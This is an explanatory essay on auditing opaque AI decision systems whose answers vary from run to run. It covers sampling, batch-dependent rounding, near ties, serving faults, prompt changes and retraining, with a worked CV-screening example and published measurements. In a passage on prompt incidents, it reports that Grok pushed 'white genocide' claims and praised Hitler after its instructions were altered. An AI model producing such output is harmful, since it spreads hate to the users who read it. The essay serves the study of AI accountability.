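# Auditing opaque AI systems whose decisions change from day to day

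## What does it mean to audit a decision made by an opaque model?

An audit of an AI system systematically evaluates it against predetermined criteria. Banks, hospitals, employers and online platforms use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people, and an audit is one way to check whether those decisions meet the law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. Many current systems are harder to audit because nobody can fully trace how their underlying models reach their outputs. Another difficulty is that some systems answer the same input differently on different occasions, for reasons that include deliberate randomness and unannounced software updates.

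Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective audits, which test a system before release or on situations that have not yet arisen. Their running example is New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, which lets employers screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate, among other figures, the rate at which the tool selects candidates of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Those rates can reveal that a tool disfavours a group, but they don't explain why it rejected a particular applicant or show whether the same CV would have passed the next day.

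*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "auditing" only for checks before deployment and calls the investigation of a past incident "AI forensics". A wider sense of "audit" that covers both is more useful for a system that varies from day to day, because the auditor has to examine the past decision and also find out what the system would do with the same case now.

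### Two senses of "black box"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because of their complexity, while COMPAS, a risk score that the US justice system relies on in bail and parole decisions, is one because its formula is secret. Experts designed COMPAS around survey questions, and based on its documentation, Rudin believes people could understand the formula if the company released it.

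Disclosure would therefore make COMPAS much easier to understand, but would help little with a neural network. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophy paper, observes that a computer system may be opaque even though nothing literally stops anyone from looking inside it. Some companies let anyone download their language models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts; *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) mentions Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models that are at least partly open. Someone who downloads such a model can read every number in it and still be unable to explain why it rated one CV above another. An opaque model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to its weights. Whether an auditor is allowed to inspect the model is a separate question of access.

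### How a model turns a CV into a label

A conventional scoring model takes a fixed list of facts, applies a fixed formula and returns a number. Rudin gives a five-line example that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, and release at 40 or later subtracts one. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50.0%, and a total of 2 to a risk of 73.1%. Two people could add up the points on paper and get the same total. Commercial scoring models may combine far more features in ways that nobody can follow, but they have the same form. Cen and Alur describe a hiring system of this type, which gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold to produce a recommendation.

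A language model predicts how a text continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so every possible next word receives a probability, as Wollowski notes in *Transformers* (2024). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery describes it as controlling how sharp or flat the distribution is.

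A language model can also classify text by predicting the next word. Lecture slides from Stanford University give the example of prompting a model with 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is more likely to come next.

Now take a constructed case, with invented numbers and no real applicant behind it. An employer sends a language model an instruction, the text of a CV and the word "Label:", and the model answers FIT or NOT FIT. For one applicant the score for FIT is 2.2 and the score for the first token of NOT FIT is 2.0, with every other token so far behind that it hardly matters. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

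P(FIT) = e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^2.0) = 9.03 / (9.03 + 7.39) ≈ 0.55

The system has a 0.55 chance of labelling the CV FIT and a 0.45 chance of labelling it NOT FIT. These numbers are its output distribution for this CV, which is the probability of each possible answer to one input. A run is one submission of one input, and it shows a single draw from the distribution. Two independent runs disagree if the first gives FIT and the second NOT FIT (0.55 × 0.45), or the reverse (0.45 × 0.55), so the chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, or 49.5%. An employer who ran this CV twice would see a label flip, a change in the decision itself, almost half the time, even though the applicant, the model and the settings stayed the same.

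The 0.55 is how often the language model labels the applicant FIT, which does not necessarily reflect her suitability. A conventional scoring model that returned 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5 would label her FIT on every run, and its 0.55 would be an estimate of something about her, perhaps her chance of doing well in the job.

Many language models write out some reasoning before they give a label, and that reasoning may nearly determine the label. The probability of FIT might be 0.99 after one line of reasoning and 0.02 after another. The 0.55 is then an average over all the texts the model might have written before the label, so an auditor can't calculate it from the token probabilities of a single run.

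### Three questions about one decision

Suppose the applicant receives a NOT FIT decision and complains. She may be asking what happened in her case, why it happened, and what the system would do if someone asked it again.

To establish what happened, the auditor needs a record, stored at the time, of the exact text that reached the model, the model's version, the settings and the label that came back. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the full prompt, including the operator's standing instructions and any documents the software retrieved, is usually lost after the request unless somebody logged it. Running the CV again can't replace this record, because a new run gives FIT with probability 0.55 whichever label the applicant received the first time.

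When a system's decisions vary between runs, an auditor can ask two different questions about why it made one. The first is what in the CV and the instructions gave FIT a probability of 0.55 when, say, a similar CV gets 0.95. The second is why this particular run came out NOT FIT. On the assumptions of the constructed case, the answer to the second question is chance, and no fact about the applicant explains it further. If the employer writes to her that a gap in her employment history led to the rejection, the auditor should bear in mind that the same CV, gap included, comes out FIT in about 55 of every 100 runs. The gap may well have lowered the probability of FIT, but it cannot explain why this run rejected her when others accepted her.

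Running the system repeatedly is the direct way to learn what it would do if asked again. If each run has a 55% chance of returning FIT for the CV, a hundred runs would return it about 55 times, with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 100 × 0.55 × 0.45). A single run shows very little, because one FIT could easily come from a system that always accepts this CV or from one that accepts it half the time.

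The usual formal description of an audit leaves out this variation. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper, Cen and Alur define the auditor's position as choosing inputs x and observing outputs f(x), which gives each input exactly one output. They add that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. One query per CV can't guarantee that for the CV system, because the auditor needs to know the probability of each label. Their broader proposal, to treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, can account for the variation if the auditor samples runs as well as cases. Runs from October describe the system in October, so applying their results to a decision from March requires some reason to think that the system stayed the same.

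*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework now under revision, pairs transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability with "why". All three concern a decision already made and don't cover whether the system would make it again.

### Accuracy, consistency, reproducibility and explanation

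An auditor who treats accuracy, consistency, reproducibility and reliability as synonyms can certify the wrong property. Accuracy, in the definition NIST takes from an international standard, is the closeness of results to the true values or to values accepted as true. Consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same answer each time it runs on an identical input. Reproducibility is the ability to obtain a past output again from the stored input and configuration. NIST's chapter doesn't define consistency or reproducibility. The closest term it defines is reliability, the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This definition assumes that someone has specified what the system must do.

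A system can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. For example, a programmer might write a short program that checks whether a CV lists the required licence, but swap the two labels by mistake. The program would label every qualified applicant NOT FIT and every unqualified one FIT, and it would give the same answers if run a thousand times.

Changes in individual decisions are harder to notice when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a screener processes the same 1,000 CVs on Monday and Tuesday. It labels 950 of them correctly on every run and each of the other 50 correctly half the time. Its accuracy is about 97.5% on both days, but roughly 25 applicants get a different label on Tuesday. Group-level selection rates of the kind that Local Law 144 requires might barely change.

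Reproducibility is also different from consistency. Software usually generates its random draws from a starting number called the seed. If the employer kept the seed, the model and the complete configuration, an auditor could in principle replay the applicant's run and get NOT FIT each time, even though two runs with new seeds would still disagree 49.5% of the time. Another system might have given this CV the same label on every run for a year, but an auditor could not reproduce that result today if the provider had withdrawn the model.

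Consistency in this sense applies only to identical inputs. Rudin notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, so if people make typing errors in 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. Two people with the same history can then receive different scores even though the formula never changes.

"Interpretability" is a contested word. NIST uses it to refer to what an output means given the system's purpose. Rudin uses it for models whose form is constrained so that people can follow them, like the five-line points table. In Rudin's sense, "interpretable" is the natural opposite of "opaque". A program can be highly interpretable and still be faulty, like the one with the swapped labels.

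An explanation is an account of why a model produced an output. It may come from a second, simpler model, from text the model generates or from a study of its internals. A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so a rule that uses race could match a model's predictions fairly well and still misstate what the model computes. In her view, the news organisation ProPublica drew this kind of unwarranted conclusion when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores.

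### Levels of access

How far an auditor can pursue any of this depends on what the auditor may see, which law, contract and the developer's goodwill determine. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give a scheme that fits the CV case with small adjustments:

- Black-box access is permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
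- Grey-box access adds some numerical detail, such as log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. A log probability of about −0.60 for FIT corresponds to 0.55.
- White-box access opens the model's weights and internal computations. Casper and colleagues include the ability to train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: documents, source code, training data, deployment details and findings from internal evaluations. Technical assistance from the developer's staff also belongs here.

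*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the first three as levels that each include the one before, and the fourth as separate. Two audits described as "grey-box" may rest on entirely different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, for example, use the term for an investigator who has logs, prompts and retrieved documents but not the model's weights.

More access to the model does not help with every question. An auditor with the weights of the simple CV system could compute the 0.55 directly, without the hundred runs, but the weights don't record which label this applicant received. Only a log would show that, if one was kept, and it probably belongs to someone other than the owner of the weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* concludes that no single actor has complete visibility, because internal teams have the deepest technical access while outside researchers and users often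 see behaviour that controlled tests miss. In the CV case, the model's provider would typically hold the weights and the employer would hold the instructions and logs, while the applicant would have only her CV and the rejection.

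## Why does the same case get a different answer on another day?

The CV screener's two labels came from a random draw, the easiest cause of variation to understand and control. The other causes are the provider's arithmetic, machines and software updates, the text around the CV, and the model's training.

### Chance in the choice of words

How often the draw goes each way depends on the temperature. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula for a token i with score z_i at temperature T:

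P(i, T) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every token in the vocabulary. Dividing the scores by a T below 1 widens the gaps between them, and a T above 1 narrows them. When only two labels are in contention, the probability at a given T depends only on the gap between their scores. In the CV case that gap is 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.20, so the formula shortens to P(FIT) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.20 / T)).

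At temperature 1, the chance of FIT is 0.55. At 0.5, the effective gap doubles to 0.40 and the chance rises to about 0.60. At 0.1, the effective gap is 2.0 and the chance is about 0.88, so two runs disagree about 21% of the time, compared with 49.5% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the top-scoring token instead, and the applicant should get FIT on every run.

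A low temperature makes the model choose the higher-scoring answer more consistently. The scores are still 2.2 and 2.0, and the model has no new information about the applicant.

The temperature also affects how an auditor should read log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues define them at temperature 1, whatever temperature the system samples at. Under that definition, a log probability of −0.60 for FIT converts to 55%, but a screener that runs at temperature 0.1 returns FIT 88% of the time.

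Providers may also limit which words can be drawn. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its Claude models use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable words until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.99, a CV with a 0.995 chance of FIT would always be labelled FIT, because the software discards the other label before the draw.

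### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

At temperature 0 the model no longer samples at random, yet commercial services still return different texts for the same request. Part of the explanation is that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each step. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right first gets 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, so the total is also rounded to 1230. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

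*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders. A language model's scores are computed from very long sums, so the order of addition can change them slightly.

Thinking Machines rejects the usual explanation for why the order of additions changes in language models. In that explanation, the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work at once and each adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which core finishes first. Some GPU programs do work this way, but the computation that turns a text into scores typically does not, because software libraries have efficient ways to combine partial sums in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines multiplied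 the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit, even though the calculation used many cores and involved rounding. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same answers.

However, no user controls the whole set of requests. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together, as a batch. If the batch is large, each core can handle an entire sum for one request. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. In the three-digit example, a single core that adds from left to right gets 1230. If one core holds the 1230 and another adds the two 4s, the combined result is 1240. The computation therefore lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server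 processes with it.

The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is. The same CV can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, even though the content of other users' texts doesn't affect the score. Thinking Machines notes that ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips have the same problem. The score can also depend on whether the server processes a long CV in one piece or several, and whether it reuses stored results for an opening passage it has already processed.

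To measure this effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, which run more slowly, all 1,000 answers were identical.

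Changing the routines removed all of the variation, which is strong evidence for the set-up they tested. Thinking Machines also calls varying load the primary reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent results. It measured no commercial services, so this wider claim assumes that those services share the same mechanism. Other causes may also contribute to their inconsistency.

### Near ties

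Rounding changes a score only slightly, so for most inputs the same token still scores highest. At temperature 0, the label can flip only in a near tie, when two answers score almost equally. The first applicant's scores are 0.20 apart, so a smaller change in that gap would not flip her label. Suppose a second applicant's CV scores 2.100 for FIT and 2.099 for NOT FIT. If a change in batch size raises only the NOT FIT score by 0.002, to 2.101, the label flips.

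At temperature 1 nobody would notice that disturbance, because the chance of FIT would move only from 0.50025 to 0.49975. Under the softmax formula with two labels, a small change in the gap changes the probability of FIT at the rate P(1 − P) / T, where P is the current probability and T is the temperature. At an exact tie the rate is 1 / (4T), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one label is clearly ahead, P(1 − P) shrinks far faster than T does, and the rate falls to zero. Lowering the temperature therefore makes most decisions steadier but makes near-tied ones extremely sensitive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for small changes in a model's weights.

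The same researchers looked for near ties on 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). They sent each endpoint many one-token prompts, each three times at temperature 0, and looked for prompts that produced more than one first token. They found at least one near tie on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% with 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that had to be allowed to generate some reasoning text before answering.

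Those percentages are shares of endpoints, and the share of inputs that are near ties is much smaller. A laboratory test ran 20,000 very short prompts on each of nine open models and found between 105 and 1,182 near ties per model, or roughly 0.5% to 6%. The prompts were arbitrary scraps of text, so these figures can't be used as a rate for CVs.

With exact arithmetic, two scores would almost never be equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observed to coarse rounding and variation between runs. Between 2 and 4, the common 16-bit format bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/64, or about 0.016. Software that stores its scores in this format would round both a 2.201 for FIT and a 2.204 for NOT FIT to 2.203125, and the label would then depend on some incidental rule or disturbance.

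Whether a near tie occurs depends on both the input and the model. When several providers served the same model, prompts that produced near ties at one provider were more likely to do so at another (an odds ratio of 2.40, where 1 would mean no association). Across different models, the odds ratio was 1.07. An applicant whose CV is a borderline case for one model may therefore be a clear case for another.

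When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, there are more points at which its answer can change. A near tie between possible next tokens anywhere in the reasoning can change the text that follows, as it did at the 103rd token in the Feynman answers. The label can then change even if the labels themselves were not close. A screening model might write "limited experience" on one run and "relevant experience" on another, and that one word may determine the label.

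### One model name, many machines

A large provider runs each model on many machines. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimised software. The company applies what it calls strict equivalence standards so that users get the same quality on every platform. But equal quality does not guarantee equal outputs, because two platforms could score the same on every benchmark and still give different labels to an applicant whose top two labels are nearly tied.

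Chauvin and colleagues name two sources of variation, batching and differences between GPUs, because they expect a commercial service to send successive requests to different GPUs. Over two weeks in August 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to continue the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities. Each token's log probability fluctuated around a steady average. That pattern fits both causes, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the outputs how much each contributed.

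Machines may also run different copies of the model. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and money but makes the weights less precise. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that some providers quietly switch to quantised copies or lighter models at busy times, but they document no case of it. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Even if that is true, the batch effect can still change individual answers, because it involves no decision to save money and doesn't necessarily make the average answer worse.

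If a compressed copy of the CV screener shifted the gap between the labels from 0.20 to, say, −0.05, then at temperature 0 every request sent to that copy would return NOT FIT, while every request sent to the full model would return FIT. Ten repeated runs might all go to the same machine and so look consistent.

Sometimes a provider runs a different model under the same name. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin and colleagues detected the switch from outputs and then found it in the company's public changelog. A customer who never read the changelog would have kept sending CVs to the old name, and the new model would have assessed them.

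### Changes behind an unchanged name

A snapshot, a named version of a model that is meant to stay the same, fixes at most the model's weights. The software that runs the model and the instructions that surround it can still change, often without notice. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with openly available weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

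The best-documented faults are Anthropic's own. Between August and early September 2025, three separate bugs degraded some of Claude's answers:

- From 5 August, the routing software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its load made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.
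- On 25 August, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

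In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround and removed it in August 2025, when they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. The effects of that fault changed with unrelated circumstances, including whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

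An outsider would have struggled to recognise any of this. During the routing fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. The fault might have affected one applicant's file repeatedly while an auditor with another account saw nothing. At first, even Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reported that the company had identified the causes.

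The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic had previously said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The faults are consistent with that statement because they arose in the infrastructure around the weights, so an employer who had pinned a snapshot would still have been exposed to them.

A later case, from spring 2026, involved settings and instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products, and says that the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models, was unaffected. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, then reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning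 from some long sessions. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, telling the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

Three incidents with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, show that prompt changes can have cruder effects. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

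In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat published, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and promised to publish its prompts from then on. It didn't say who had made the change or give the exact new text.

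The third incident began on the night of 7 July and lasted 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed the incident to an update in the code that feeds the chatbot, which had brought back outdated instructions. The company removed lines to see the effect and identified a few as responsible, including an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI's statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

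These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can do little to check them. If they are right, the weights stayed the same in all three Grok incidents while the system's behaviour changed overnight. The July fault also suggests that publishing prompts has a limit, because faulty code may send something other than what the company published and meant to send.

### Changed surroundings

xAI found that the July instructions also made Grok echo earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones, so identical questions could get different replies in different threads. A model responds to all the text it receives, and the user's question may be a small part of it.

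A CV screener can have the same weakness without any fault in the software. The employer's system might retrieve the current job description from a database and place it before the CV, or add notes on recent hires. It might call a tool, such as a web search for the applicant's former employer, whose results change from week to week. Some systems store past exchanges and insert parts of them into new ones. If a recruiter pastes one CV after another into a single conversation, the earlier CVs become part of the input for the later ones.

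Suppose a colleague adds a sentence asking for continuous recent employment to the job description, raising the NOT FIT score from 2.0 to 2.4. The gap is now −0.20. At temperature 1, the applicant's chance of FIT falls from 0.55 to 0.45, a change too small to detect reliably in a handful of runs. At temperature 0, her label changes from always FIT to always NOT FIT.

This looks to the recruiter like the same case with a new answer, but the input has changed, so the new label isn't evidence of inconsistency. An auditor could see the difference only if the complete text from each occasion was logged.

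Text can also go missing from the context around a case. In March 2026, a Claude Code bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, discarding older reasoning at every turn from then on. Users noticed the tool becoming forgetful and repetitive, although their instructions had not changed.

### Retraining

Developers replace models, and a new model may give the same person a different decision even if it is just as accurate overall as the old one. Many sets of weights can fit the same data about equally well, and training can produce a different set each time because it usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. When models with similar accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same people, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

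Two versions of a system can be equally accurate and still give many people different answers. If an old and a new screener each label 90% of the same 1,000 CVs correctly, each makes 100 mistakes. With only two possible labels, exactly one screener is wrong whenever they disagree. They would therefore agree on every applicant if they made exactly the same mistakes, and disagree on 200, the maximum, if they had no mistakes in common. If their mistakes were statistically independent, they would disagree on 180 applicants on average (1,000 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

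Conventional scoring models can change their answer to the same case just as language models can, for instance when an employer refits its scoring formula every quarter on fresh data. When the old and new formulas are equally accurate overall, the accuracy figure doesn't show which one is right about a particular applicant.

Small updates can have a similar but smaller effect. Chauvin and colleagues note that fine-tuning, further training on new examples, typically alters all of a model's weights, and that fine-tuning in one subject is known to affect answers in others. In their experiments on five open models, they could often detect a single training step on a single conversation from the model's response to the letter "x". A provider that retrains a model to resist misuse might therefore change the decisions on some CVs, starting with those that were nearly tied, without having thought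 about hiring.

In the table below, "the user" is the employer who calls the model.

| Cause | Time scale | Can the user see it? | Does fixing the snapshot remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Every run | Yes, by repeating the request; the temperature is visible if the service exposes it | No; a temperature of 0 removes the draw |
| Rounding that varies with batch size | From one request to the next, with server load | Only as an occasional different answer | No |
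| Routing to other hardware or software | From one request to the next, or longer if routing is sticky | Rarely | No |
| Compressed copy of the model | Hours or longer | Rarely | Only if the snapshot also fixes the numerical format |
| Fault or update in the serving software | Hours to weeks | Usually only if the provider reports it | No |
| Changed system prompt or default setting | Hours to weeks, or until the next change | Yes if the employer controls it; otherwise only if the operator discloses it | No |
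| Changed documents, memory, tools or history | From one request to the next | Yes, if the employer logs the complete input | No |
| Retraining or replacement of the model | Each release | Yes, if the provider changes the version name or announces the switch | Yes, for as long as the provider keeps serving the old version |

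## How often do real systems change their decisions?

Published estimates of how often systems change their output range from almost never to most of the time, largely because researchers count different things. Some compare whole texts character by character, while others compare only the final label. A text can change while the decision stays the same, so the rate at which texts change is a poor estimate of how often an applicant would get a different label.

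*Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a March 2026 preprint by Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, reports 4,104 experiments covering eight models and five API providers. At temperature 0 with fixed seeds, models behind a commercial API reproduced their own text output only 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, cites the result more narrowly, as an average over the two models that performed every task. The tasks included summarising scientific text, where many words can change without affecting the substance. The 22.1% figure is therefore good evidence that commercial services vary at temperature 0, but it doesn't measure how often decisions change.

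### The same request to 14 deployments

Suzuki's own experiment counted changed labels separately from changed texts. Each prompt contained public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a blood glucose meter and one requirement for the manufacturer's studies. The model had to label the requirement Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine, give a reason, and quote the passages it relied on.

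The experiment tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, for a total of 14 model-service pairs, or deployments. It used 70 prompts, ranging from about 12,000 to 500,000 characters. Each deployment received every prompt five times on one day and five times on the next, in byte-identical requests.

All 14 deployments changed some part of their output on at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. The table gives the first day's results for six of them. The middle columns show the number of prompts, out of 70, on which at least one of the five runs differed. The last column is the chance that two runs of the same prompt give different labels, averaged over the prompts.

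| Model and service | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed | Chance that two labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |

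In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to check whether a study included at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. On its third run, it cited precision studies that used ten meters and answered Satisfied. On its fourth, it cited different studies from the same document, in which the manufacturer tested five meters with two replicates each, and answered Not satisfied. The other three runs gave Cannot determine. An expert who saw only one of the opposite answers would have seen a definite verdict supported by quotations, and no sign that other runs had given different answers.

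Most label changes were less stark. On the first day, labels changed for 101 prompt-deployment pairs, and in 81 of those at least one run answered "Cannot determine". Some of the other 20 may reflect missing answers. Over the main experiment, 39 calls to the two OpenAI models hit the output limit without returning a readable answer, and Suzuki counts each such call as different from every other run.

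The passages the models cited as evidence were less stable than their labels. Even among prompts where all five labels agreed, the cited passages differed on up to 30 per deployment. The true number may be higher, because the comparison treats two quotations as the same passage if they overlap by a single character. A CV screener with this weakness could reject an applicant five times and cite a different part of her CV each time, so the reasons in her rejection letter would depend on which run the employer used.

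Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each day, on every prompt, so a test confined to one day would have found no variation. However, the label changed between the first day and the second on one prompt through one Google service and on two prompts through the other, although the model's name stayed the same. If each run had independently produced one of two equally likely labels, five of one followed by five of the other would occur once in 512 attempts (2 × 0.5^10), and less often if the labels were not equally likely. Something that stayed constant within each day and differed between them is a more likely explanation, but Suzuki measured the services from outside and does not attribute the variation to a cause.

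A zero in the table is weak evidence that any single prompt's label is stable. If each run has a chance c of departing from the usual label, five runs all show the usual label with probability (1 − c)^5. This probability falls to 5% when c is about 0.45, so five identical labels rule out only a chance of change above about 45% per run, at 95% confidence. The applicant whose CV is labelled FIT 55% of the time would get five identical labels about 7% of the time (0.55^5 + 0.45^5), and an applicant with a 95% chance of FIT would get them about 77% of the time.

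Suzuki, the sole author, works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that funded the research and sells a rival system designed to give identical outputs. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, although the counts are simple and Suzuki promises to release the prompts and responses. The 70 prompts come from only 49 distinct combinations of device and requirement, all about blood glucose meters. The selection rule also favoured requirements for which the model had to search the documents for evidence, which Suzuki considers the hard case for reproducibility, so easier tasks may well produce lower rates. The experiment didn't measure which labels were correct.

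### Repeated CV screening

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested a task much closer to the constructed CV case. They took 572 English CVs from a public dataset, sorted them into 11 occupations, and compared each CV with one job description for its occupation. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol rated each CV on seven criteria, such as required skills and relevant experience. Software then combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 and labelled the CV FIT if it scored at least 50.

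The researchers ran the unchanged CVs seven times at the default temperature, the only one these models accept when reasoning is on. They also tested two decision models, JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text.

| Model | Labels that differ from the CV's usual label | Shortlist disagreement | Typical variation in score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
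| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% | 4.11 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% | 1.43 points |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.50 points |
| Laya | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 points |

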